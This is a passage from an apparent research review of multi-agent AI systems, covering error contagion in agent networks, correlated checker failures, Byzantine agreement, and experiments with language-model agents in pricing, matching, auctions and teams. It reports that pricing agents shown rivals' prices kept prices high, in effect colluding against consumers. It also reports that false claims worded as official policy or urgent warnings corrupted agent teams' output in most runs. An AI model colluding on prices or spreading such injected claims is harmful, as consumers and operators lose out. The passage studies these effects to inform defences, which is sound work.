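Hubs matter less in some other settings. In Watts's model, highly connected agents are especially likely to start cascades when links are sparse or very unevenly distributed. In dense random networks, most cascades start with ordinary agents because there are more of them. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that common measures of importance in a network may misidentify the most dangerous banks. When losses are large, the most dangerous bank is the one closest to all the others, with distance measured by how losses pass between them.

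Caps on links are risky when a designer doesn't know which kind of contagion to expect, because a cap that stops simple contagion can make agents easier to persuade under Watts's rule. Barriers between groups are safer because they limit the spread of errors under both rules. They also limit the spread of large losses, but they prevent groups from sharing small ones.

Agents with fixed behaviour can themselves act as barriers. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, PNAS, March 2026) models individuals who play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy those who do well. Some positions in the network are held by bots, which follow a fixed rule and never copy anyone. In the main example, which has 800 positions with four neighbours each, cooperation was highest when bots filled between 40% and 50% of the positions.

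Bots separate cooperators from the defectors who would exploit them. Too many bots, however, break up clusters of cooperators and block the contacts through which defectors would learn to cooperate. Bots that reward cooperation and punish defection work best. Fu and colleagues' formula gives 42% cooperation without bots and about 78% with the best share of bots. Even bots that do nothing raise cooperation to about 56% by reducing the number of links between individuals. Raising cooperation above half takes a much smaller share than the best one, about 5% for bots that reward and punish and 17% for bots that do nothing.

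These percentages depend on the payoffs and on the assumption that payoffs influence copying only weakly, so they aren't targets for a real platform. Fu and colleagues also tried bots driven by language models in small simulated networks and again found an intermediate optimum, but the bots were still steering simulated imitators, not people or other language models.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

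Extra checkers add nothing if they share all their blind spots, as in the earlier example, and sharing even some makes them much less useful. If three checkers each miss 5% of errors independently, all three miss only 0.0125% (0.05³). If a fifth of each checker's misses instead come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a blind spot in the model they share, that cause alone makes them all miss 1% of errors. The remaining 4% adds 0.0064% (0.04³), so the total is about 80 times the figure for independent checkers.

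Adding a fourth checker with the same weakness leaves the total at about 1%. If the designer cuts the shared portion from a fifth of misses to a fiftieth, the total for three checkers falls to about 0.11%. When a common cause accounts for most of the joint misses, finding a checker that fails differently helps more than adding several that fail the same way.

Misses can coincide even without a shared flaw, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose each of three checkers misses 41% of the hardest tenth of errors and 1% of the rest, for an average of 5%. If they work independently on each document, all three miss 0.69% of errors, which is 55 times the rate found by multiplying their average miss rates. To detect this, the designer has to give all the checkers the same documents and count the errors that all of them miss, because testing each checker's average accuracy would not reveal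 it.

A system is sometimes more reliable when its agents' failures coincide. If a task needs 20 agents in sequence and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chain succeeds 82% of the time when failures are independent, but 99% of the time when all the agents fail on the same tasks.

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote separately. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After all 27 passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million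 random inputs.

The programs were individually quite reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. The programmers were students working on one problem, so the exact rate may not apply to other software. The result still shows that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently, and there is less reason to expect independent failures from language models trained on similar data than from programmers who never met.

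In the preprint *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) claims a limit on the error rate of systems in which an action needs two approvals, allowing for correlated errors. To use such a limit, an operator still has to measure the correlation.

Variety among checkers can also conflict with preventing cascades. Checkers from different suppliers may share fewer blind spots, but they may also differ more in how easily others persuade them, and in Watts's model such differences make cascades more likely. A designer can avoid much of this conflict by having checkers give their verdicts before they see one another's.

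### Agreement despite faulty members

Sometimes a group must agree on one decision even though a few members may send false or contradictory messages. Computer scientists call this Byzantine agreement, after a story about generals who must coordinate an attack when some of them may be traitors. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) required all loyal members to make the same decision, and to follow the leader's order if the leader is loyal. With ordinary messages, this is possible only if fewer than one third of the members are traitors.

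A group of three agents is too small to cope with one faulty member. Suppose agent A tells B to release a payment, but C tells B that A said to hold it. Either C is lying or A gave them different instructions. B can't tell which, so it has to release the payment in case A is honest. If A is the faulty one and told C to hold the payment, C has to hold it for the same reason. The two honest agents, B and C, then do opposite things.

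A fourth member solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A told them, and each follows the majority. If D lies, B and C still each have two matching reports. If A lies, the three honest agents all see the same set of reports and reach the same decision. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so a group of 17 can tolerate five. Digital signatures can remove this one-third limit, because C can no longer misreport what A signed. But the limit still applies, even with signatures, if messages can be delayed for an unknown length of time.

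The limit applies to the number of faulty agents, whatever made them fail. If each of 17 agents is independently faulty 5% of the time, six or more are faulty at once about 0.012% of the time. If a fifth of those faults come from a flaw all the agents share, six or more are faulty at once at least 1% of the time. To keep one bad model from causing more faults than the limit allows, an operator should run no more than five of the 17 agents on any one model, which requires at least four models.

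Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct. If all the honest agents start with the same false belief, a protocol that works perfectly will make them act on it together.

### Messages that change and links that move

The infection model gives every agent the same transmission probability, but language-model agents rewrite what they pass on. Suppose that on the ring of 17 agents, nine in ten versions of a false claim have a transmission probability of 0.1, and the tenth is more persuasive and has a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.14, which gives a growth factor of 0.98, so the error appears to die out. But if agents repeat the persuasive wording once they have accepted it, that version has a growth factor of 1.7. The designer therefore needs to know how fast the most persuasive version spreads, but that version may not exist yet at the time of testing.

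Recovery isn't a fixed number either. An agent may accept a correction but leave the false claim in its notes, then believe the claim again when it next reads them. Thresholds have a similar weakness, because an agent can't easily tell three independent reports from three rewordings of one report.

Links also change. In *Susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics on the rewired configuration model*, St-Onge, Young and colleagues (2017) studied contagion on networks that keep reshuffling their links. They predict that, at any finite rate of reshuffling, the threshold falls towards zero as the best-connected member gains more and more links. Language-model agents could also open new links in response to an error, for example by asking others for help. An operator's earlier map of the network would then be out of date while the error was spreading.

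Limiting how many agents each agent takes messages from is more robust than relying on a map of the network. If each of the 17 agents takes messages from at most two others in any step, its chance of being in error is at most 0.7 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9 times the highest chance in the group one step earlier. The error therefore dies out even if the links change at every step and nobody knows what they are, as long as every version of the message has a transmission probability below 0.15. A platform that carries all the messages can enforce this limit by counting senders. But the count has to include shared files, since a file that all 17 agents use makes each of them a neighbour of the other 16.

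## Experiments with language-model agents in markets and allocation rules

By changing one feature of an experiment at a time, researchers can test whether language-model agents have fixed objectives and respond predictably to incentives. If they do, their behavior should change when the payoffs change but stay much the same when only the wording changes. Results from recent experiments on pricing, matching, auctions and cooperation are mixed.

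### One model, two price levels

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier findings. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that pairs of Q-learning programs could hold prices above the Nash equilibrium of a market that opens only once. Later researchers found that the result depended on how much the programs explored, how alike they were and how the market was structured. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models given a detailed history of the market, including their rivals' prices, also set high prices.

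The main market in the 2026 study is more competitive than those. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 0.10 a unit to supply. In each period, the cheaper seller gets all 1,000 units of demand, or the sellers split it equally if their prices tie. Buyers pay at most 0.36, and prices normally move in steps of 0.013.

If both sellers charge 0.36, each earns 130 per period. A seller that drops its price by one step takes every customer and earns 247. Undercutting raises a seller's profit at every shared price above 0.126. At 0.126, a seller earns 13 whether or not it undercuts. The one-shot equilibrium prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. Unlike analysts of German petrol prices, the experimenters know the competitive price exactly.

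Ordinary learning algorithms mostly end up at that price. Bichler and colleagues tested all 28 pairings of seven algorithms, including each one against itself, and ran each pairing ten times for ten million periods per run. In 25 pairings, prices finished in the equilibrium range.

They then had copies of one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compete against each other under different arrangements.

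| | Raw-history agents | Summary agents |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model decides | Every period | Every 25 or 50 periods |
| What it reads | Each of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices | Average results for each price it has tried |
| What it produces | One price | A probability for each of 21 prices |
| Runs | 5 of 300 periods | 10 of 2,000 periods for each interval |
| Consumers' share of the surplus | 15% | 95% |

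The surplus on each unit is the difference between 0.36 and 0.10, so these shares correspond to average prices of about 0.32 and 0.11. The agents ran on the same model and faced the same payoffs.

To find out which settings mattered, the researchers used a second market in which the goods differ, so a seller that charges slightly more keeps some of its customers. They measured prices on an index where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. They started from the raw-history arrangement, changed the settings, and ran each version five times.

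| Change to the raw-history arrangement | Effect on the price index |
|---|---|
| Choose from 21 fixed prices | Stays near 1 |
| Give probabilities instead of one price | Stays near 1 |
| Shorten the raw history | No reduction |
| Hide the rival's price | Roughly halves |
| Replace the raw history with a summary | Roughly halves |
| Hide the rival's price and summarise the history | Falls further |
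| Full summary arrangement, deciding every 50 periods | 0.13 |

The information the agents could see mattered much more than the form of their answers. The instructions don't explain the gap either, because the summary agents that decided every 50 periods had the same profit-seeking instructions as the raw-history agents. Individual runs varied widely when the information changed, so the halving is approximate.

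The agents' written notes fit this explanation. When agents saw raw histories and rival prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how it might react or how to avoid a price war. When agents saw summaries and couldn't see rival prices, only 3–6% did. Such notes may not reveal what drove a decision, but it would be hard for an agent to maintain a tacit agreement with a rival whose prices it never sees.

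No single equilibrium prediction fits both arrangements, because their payoffs are the same. The one-shot equilibrium describes the agents given summaries well but describes those given the raw history poorly. The folk theorem for repeated games allows both outcomes but doesn't predict which will occur. An analyst also needs to know what data each agent receives, which the company deploying it usually decides.

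### Mixed markets and other competitors

How each kind of agent behaves against its own kind isn't enough to predict a mixed market. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that decided every period. When both could see the other's prices, the raw-history agent kept its price at 0.36 for the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time, priced one step lower the rest of the time, and took 66% of the profit.

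When the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, prices moved in cycles and averaged 0.26, about twice the highest equilibrium price. The summary agent learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and it took 71% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed or summarised market data. The index results support this, but the mixed market shows that hiding prices from one agent may not be enough.

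Adding sellers didn't reliably lower prices. Three raw-history agents ended with an average market price of 0.26, and four settled at 0.36. In markets with three sellers of mixed types, prices ended between 0.112 and 0.118. Prices were also high with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in a market that paired a raw-history agent with one that saw a summary. The two agents split the profit evenly without reasoning, but one took 96% of it with reasoning. Each of these mixed and larger markets was run only once, for 300 periods, so the results don't show how often such outcomes occur.

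A fast competitor can bring high prices down. In another single run, an ordinary learning algorithm that could see the raw-history agent's prices set its own one or two steps lower and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the raw-history agent stopped keeping its prices high, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

High profits are a poor sign of high prices. In ten runs against each of four ordinary algorithms, summary agents that decided every 25 periods earned 71–72% of the profit, mainly by charging less while the algorithms were still exploring. Consumers kept 72–84% of the surplus in those markets. A competition authority that looked only for unusually large profits would have investigated the seller that was charging less.

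### Regret and the efficiency bounds

Roughgarden's efficiency bounds cover agents whose strategies never stabilize, provided their regret is low. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2025), Park and colleagues asked whether language models meet that condition. The pricing experiments provide partial evidence on this question.

Bichler and colleagues compared the regret of the summary agents that decided every 25 periods with that of the four algorithms these agents competed against. Over 2,000 periods, the language model's regret averaged about 17 units of profit per period lower, or 6.5% of a monopolist's profit. But algorithms of this kind can need between 100,000 and ten million periods to settle, so 2,000 periods may have been too few for the language model's competitors.

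Agents that keep prices high do much worse on this measure. If two agents both stay at 0.36, each earns 130 per period, while a constant price of 0.347 would have earned 247 against the same rival prices. Each agent's regret is therefore 117 per period. Not undercutting may still be the right choice, because a real rival would have responded. But regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so these agents do not meet Roughgarden's condition.

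Low regret in one experiment doesn't guarantee low regret in the next. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple program that imitates the summary agents. It keeps much of its previous probabilities, gives more weight to prices that recently made money and explores only slightly higher prices. They found that certain sequences of rival prices would make the program's regret grow in proportion to time. This was shown only for the program, but it gives no reason to expect the language model to do better.

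If Roughgarden's inequality holds for the game, a designer can still apply it to the regret measured in a log, but the resulting bound covers only the logged period.

The bound may also miss what the designer cares about. In the market with identical goods, every customer buys at any price up to 0.36, so the total surplus is the same whether consumers keep 95% of it or 15%, and an efficiency bound doesn't separate these outcomes. In the market with differentiated goods, high prices reduced total welfare. The raw-history agents lost 12.9% of the total welfare available at the one-shot equilibrium, compared with 0.8% under the full summary arrangement.

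Low regret does not guarantee low prices either. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that sellers of identical goods can have low ordinary regret while prices stay above the competitive level. Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one price with some other price. If both sellers' swap regret shrinks to zero, neither can average more than 13 units of profit per period. Swap regret would be more useful for a competition authority to measure than ordinary regret.

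### Honest reports in matching markets

Some allocation problems, such as assigning students to schools, have no prices. For these, designers often use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley invented. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school tentatively keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until nobody is rejected.

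Suppose applicant 1 prefers company Y, then X, then Z, while applicants 2 and 3 prefer X, then Y, then Z. Company X ranks the applicants 1, 3, 2, and company Y ranks them 2, 1, 3. Company Z will take anyone.

| Round | New applications | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to Y, 2 and 3 to X | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to Y | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to X | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to Y | 3 |
| 5 | 3 to Z | None |

Applicant 1 ends up at X, 2 at Y and 3 at Z. This matching is stable, meaning that no applicant and company would both rather have each other than their current partners. Applicants can safely report their true preferences, because acceptances are tentative and applying to a favourite first never hurts an applicant's chances with later choices.

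However, applicants 1 and 2 would both prefer to swap places. Applicant 3 set off the chain of rejections by applying to X, and gained nothing from it. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) finds such applications, removes them and runs the procedure again. Applicant 1 then gets Y, 2 gets X, and 3 still gets Z. But under EADA, applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

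A third procedure, top trading cycles, has each applicant point to its favourite company and each company point to its highest-ranked applicant. Each applicant in a closed loop is matched with the company it pointed to, and the process repeats for those who remain. Applicants can't gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the procedure gives the same result as EADA. Neither procedure guarantees a stable matching, and this one is unstable because applicant 3 and company X prefer each other to their assigned matches.

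*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested these three procedures, two other mechanisms and two kinds of free negotiation. In each trial, five language-model agents applied to five others, and there were 100 trials for every combination of procedure, preferences and cover story (jobs, high schools or nurseries). All the agents knew one another's preferences, which makes it easiest to find a profitable lie. In the free negotiations, the agents had up to 30 rounds of conversation to find partners.

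The formal mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than negotiation did. The agents also reported their preferences honestly at substantially higher rates than people in comparable experiments by Cerrone and colleagues, where the rates were 45–55% under deferred acceptance and 65–70% under EADA. The size of this gap depends on which human experiment is used for comparison, because human rates under deferred acceptance range from about 30% to 72%. Under top trading cycles, they were 87–96% in one experiment and 56–72% in another.

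Before collecting data, Hoshino and colleagues predicted that language models would be less honest than people under EADA because the models would be more strategic, but the models were more honest. Top trading cycles did not always produce more honest reports than EADA, even though it is the only one of the two under which an agent never does worse by reporting honestly.

If incentives were the main reason for the agents' honesty, they should have been most honest where lying could never help them. The results fit better with a general tendency to report preferences as given. Alternatively, the agents may have looked for a useful lie under EADA and failed to find one, since such lies can be hard to work out even with full information. The difference matters to a designer because a general tendency to be honest might disappear when a user tells the agent to get the best result by any means.

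### Auctions and bargaining

The choice of model can also determine whether an agent bids honestly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, in a second-price auction. Three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and each model took part in 30 auctions. The bidder with the highest value won every time.

With Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid was exactly 90, the bidder's true value, in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1, it was 90 only once and ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder still won every time because the next bidder's value was only 65, but a bid of 75 would have lost to an honest rival with a value of 80. An operator who checked only whether the right bidder won could have replaced Llama 4 Scout with Llama 3.1 without noticing that the bids were no longer honest.

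In a bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference. If each takes all of its preferred good, their total value is 400. Splitting both goods evenly gives only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

| Format | Value of agreed deals, Llama 3.1 | Value of agreed deals, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% of maximum | 76% |
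| Fixed format for offers | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed format, with a program checking each message | 78% | 83% |

Free conversation produced deals worth about as much as an even split. Both fixed formats brought the agreement rate to 100%, but the agents still left at least a sixth of the possible value unclaimed. Checking messages made the results less variable but had little effect on the average.

The evidence is limited to two small models from one family, with 30 trials in each condition. Measurement errors also caused some of the apparent failures. In one set of 30 conversations, the software recorded three failures to agree, but the transcripts showed that two of them were agreements. In the auction, another software error at first made Llama 4 Scout look less honest than it was. In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks, and they succeeded in only one of 24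 attempts.

### Changing what agents know

A designer who can't change payoffs may be able to change what agents know about one another. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) placed 20 agents running Llama 3 70B in a random network, where each pair had a 25% chance of being linked. Linked agents played a prisoner's dilemma 20 times. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one agent defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0.

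Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller that chose what each agent saw at each step but could not change the payoffs or the links. They compared it with three fixed rules and ran each method ten times.

| Information shown to agents | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the controller | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves, plus the agent's own record and its neighbours' | 76% | 88% |
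| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves, plus both players' individual records | 11% | 4% |

The controller beat the best fixed rule by 12 percentage points, but the fixed rules differed from each other by up to 65 points. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit by picking the right fixed rule, and could do serious damage by picking the wrong one. Showing agents their partner's record nearly eliminated cooperation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to agents becoming less forgiving of partners who had cooperated less in the past.

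The wording of the prompts also had large effects. At first the agents always defected on the opening move. Adding one sentence telling them to act as if they were taking part in the scenario raised opening cooperation to about 50%, with no change in the payoffs. The researchers initially gave cooperation rates as numbers, but switched to "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" because the agents reacted too sharply to thresholds such as 70%.

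They made these adjustments before training the controller, partly to ensure that the agents responded sensibly to the information it would provide. The 88% figure therefore applies to agents whose prompts they had already tuned to make the agents governable. A platform could not assume that its customers' agents had been tuned this way.

### Better incentives or better-behaved agents

The matching results are the best evidence that incentives work better on language models than on people. In many human experiments, a large share of participants misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. The models misreported much less often. If that holds for newer models and in markets with real stakes, designers could use mechanisms that people find too confusing.

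But the results under EADA suggest that the models' honesty is not mainly a response to incentives. In the pricing and cooperation experiments, behaviour changed greatly while the payoffs stayed the same. Fixed objectives could explain some of these changes, since a profit-seeking agent may reasonably act differently when it can see its rival's prices. The change in the agents' opening moves is harder to explain this way, because the sentence that caused it contained no new information about the game.

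Overall, the evidence better supports the view that results depend on prompts and on the information agents receive. Agents can still be predictable when the model, prompt and data stay the same. Bichler and colleagues' imitation program predicted the summary agents' final prices with an average error of 0.02, or about one and a half price steps, in runs that weren't used to fit it. A designer can therefore measure how a particular set of agents responds and use the results, but has to measure again when the model, the prompt or the data changes.

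Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by keeping the wording almost identical and changing only the payment rule. For example, they could switch from a second-price auction to one in which winners pay their own bids, where agents should bid below their values. An agent that bids its full value under both rules is bidding honestly out of habit, and will overpay whenever honest bidding isn't the best strategy.

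## Experiments with teams and networks of agents

Researchers can use teams of language-model agents to test whether the pattern of connections between agents predicts failure and whether agents err independently, because they can control which agents communicate and run the same task many times. So far, the results depend less on the connections than network theory suggests, and copies of one model often make the same choice.

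### Team structure matters less than the task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct contact between members. The study tested 260 configurations with identical tools and prompts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

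The table shows how each task's best and worst teams changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
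| Command-line work | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The centralised team was the best choice for financial analysis and the worst for command-line work. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. A designer can therefore predict little about a team's success from its structure without also knowing whether the task divides into parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while others studied regulation and operations. In one Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned two trivial steps, the lookup and an inventory check, to separate agents and used much of its budget on messages.

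Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But they report about five times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents as for hybrid teams, whose success rate was almost the same. Hybrid teams must therefore have used about five times as many of the tokens counted, perhaps because the count includes messages as well as reasoning. If so, the comparison favors teams more than one with equal total tokens would.

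### What the regression can and can't predict

The researchers also tried to predict each configuration's success from its features. Their full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fit. A much simpler version, using only the model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so everything the researchers measured about coordination adds about 0.013. That gain is far smaller than the standard deviation of the full regression's R² across rounds of validation, which was 0.170.

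The regression is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success rates. It picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% by chance. However, it was wrong about three newer models on the web research tasks. It predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams succeeded 39–44% of the time, while the best centralised or decentralised teams reached 48–50%.

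Kim and colleagues' most practical claim is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. However, the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. They say the finding survives a correction for having only six sets of tasks, but the coefficient that survives (p = 0.004) shows that teams also tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The coefficient for the claim itself, that teams help less as the single agent improves, has p = 0.105 after the same correction.

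### Two error figures that are easy to misread

The current version of the paper still reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but it now labels these figures "trace-level". They are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

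The paper puts a team's failure rate, the relevant measure for wrong answers, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The average success rates it reports give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three kinds.

Trace-level amplification is also a weak predictor of success. It has no significant effect on its own (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate is significant at p = 0.022, but not after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested.

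The regression was unlikely to isolate an effect in any case. Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement one value for amplification, one for overhead and so on, and used those values for every set of tasks. With five arrangements, there were only five combinations of values, too few to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of everything else that distinguishes a centralised team from an independent one.

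The study also didn't test majority voting among independent agents, which reliability engineers would want to try. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so errors could not pass between them. Their results were poor at least partly because nobody checked their answers before combining them. The study gives designers more reason to add a check at that point than to prefer any particular network.

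### Fitting the contagion model to real agents

Errors can't spread in an independent team, but they can in most other teams. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted an infection model much like the earlier one to teams of five language-model agents. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as infected when its output contained it exactly. They ran each arrangement 20 times, with five rounds per run. In the table, transmission and recovery are per-round probabilities, defined as in the earlier model.

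| Arrangement | Transmission | Recovery | Spectral radius | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because each fit adjusts two numbers to match only four points. Recovery may also have been so rare because a codeword contradicts nothing an agent knows, so agents had no reason to reject it.

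The variation in transmission is a more serious problem. The model treats transmission as a property of the agents and represents the network separately, so the same agents should have roughly the same value in every arrangement, but the values range from 0.37 to 0.92. An agent that reads four messages may give each one less attention than an agent that reads only one. The fitting method may also contribute to the difference, because it starts every agent at the group's average infection rate even though the codeword began with one agent. Whatever the cause, a designer can't measure transmission between two agents and use the result to predict how a fully connected team will behave.

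### Why a spectral radius of zero didn't protect the chain

According to the threshold criterion, a small error grows if the transmission rate multiplied by the spectral radius exceeds the recovery rate. In a one-way chain, no message can return to an earlier agent, so the spectral radius is zero. The predicted growth factor is 0.995 per round, so the error should slowly die out, but in the experiment it reached 92% of the agents.

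Both results follow from the same model. The criterion describes the long run, when the chain does recover. The first agent drops the error after 200 rounds on average and cannot get it back from the others, and the agents further down the chain recover later. But the experiment lasted only five rounds. Suppose an error starts with the first of five agents, each link passes it on with probability 0.92 per round, and nobody recovers. After four more rounds, it will have reached an average of 94% of the agents. Many real workflows are also chains that run once and stop, so they end before the long-run recovery can happen.

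Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic, not a deployment guarantee, and the threshold margins they tabulate are for a star and a fully connected team, where the problem does not arise. The criterion has a different weakness in those networks, because when recovery is close to zero, almost any network with a loop is above the threshold, and a designer can't use the criterion to tell which one is safer. A limit of two senders per agent stopped the error in the earlier example because agents recovered 30% of the time. At the recovery rates in the table, an error could persist in a loop even with one sender per agent. For a short job, it is more useful to ask how many agents an error can reach before the job ends.

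### Where an error starts and how it reads

Xie and colleagues also tested six widely used software frameworks for building teams, this time with a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, although the teams included reviewers.

In the two star-shaped frameworks, a false notice infected 100% of the team when given to the central agent, but only about 10% and 16% when given to a worker. The theory correctly predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. In a star with three workers, an error at the central agent should excite the fastest-growing pattern 1.7 times as strongly as an error at a worker, but the observed infection rates differed by factors of 10.3 and 6.3. In one of the frameworks, the central agent seems to have filtered out much of what the workers sent it, which the model doesn't represent.

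Wording had an even larger effect in some tests. A bare false claim rarely affected the final product, but when the researchers presented a false claim as official policy or an urgent warning, it corrupted the product in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. LangGraph, which is star-shaped like CrewAI, had a rate of 98–100%. Systems with the same layout can differ this much because their software routes and reuses messages differently.

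The infection model was less accurate on these attack logs than on the codeword. Its estimate of the share of agents infected was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer returns it to the sender for correction. Depending on the operating mode, an uncertain claim either passes with a warning label or goes through a separate check.

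The mode that used the fewest tokens, about 21,000 per usable result, kept the false claim out of the final product in 89% of runs. The strictest mode did so in 94% of runs but used about 58,000 tokens per usable result. These figures are averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the claim. In the worst combination of framework and wording, that first mode succeeded in only 58% of runs. The separate check relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, and an operator may not have the correct answer on file.

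When the researchers removed the step that blocks or returns claims, leaving only detection, just 3% of runs avoided infection, about the same as with no defence. Asking agents to review their own messages also rarely worked when the false claim looked official or urgent, with success rates of 1–19%.

Based on the fitted values, the layer seems to delay an error without ending it. In the star, it cut transmission from 0.42 to between 0.04 and 0.07, and the final share of infected agents fell from 80% to between 4% and 18%. But fitted recovery was zero, so both arrangements tested remained above the threshold, with growth of 7–15% per round. At that rate, a small error doubles every five to ten rounds. The delay may be enough for a short task, but a group that runs for weeks would also need a way to remove errors that get through.

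### Large groups with a shared forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with larger groups of agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on an assigned piece of code.

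With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were outside the core code, and the separate agents had been told to search inside it. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within the core code, so the group's freedom to choose where to look may explain much of its advantage.

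Anthropic calls the two searches largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but those 12 were more than half of the 21 that the separate agents found. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. About 130 of the group's finds were in the core code. If the two searches were independent, the core code would contain about 230 flaws that these methods can find (21 × 130 / 12), and roughly 90 of them would still be undiscovered. But if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, as copies of one model might, more than 90 remain, and a company that assumed independence would think its software safer than it is.

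Coordination was harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups organised themselves, some had assigned roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. The type of organisation made little difference, but the instructions didn't restrict which agents could contact each other, so the experiment didn't test a fixed network.

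The choice of model made a large difference to how the agents worked together, though none of the groups produced a good game. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents worked on shared files.

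### Copies that make the same choice

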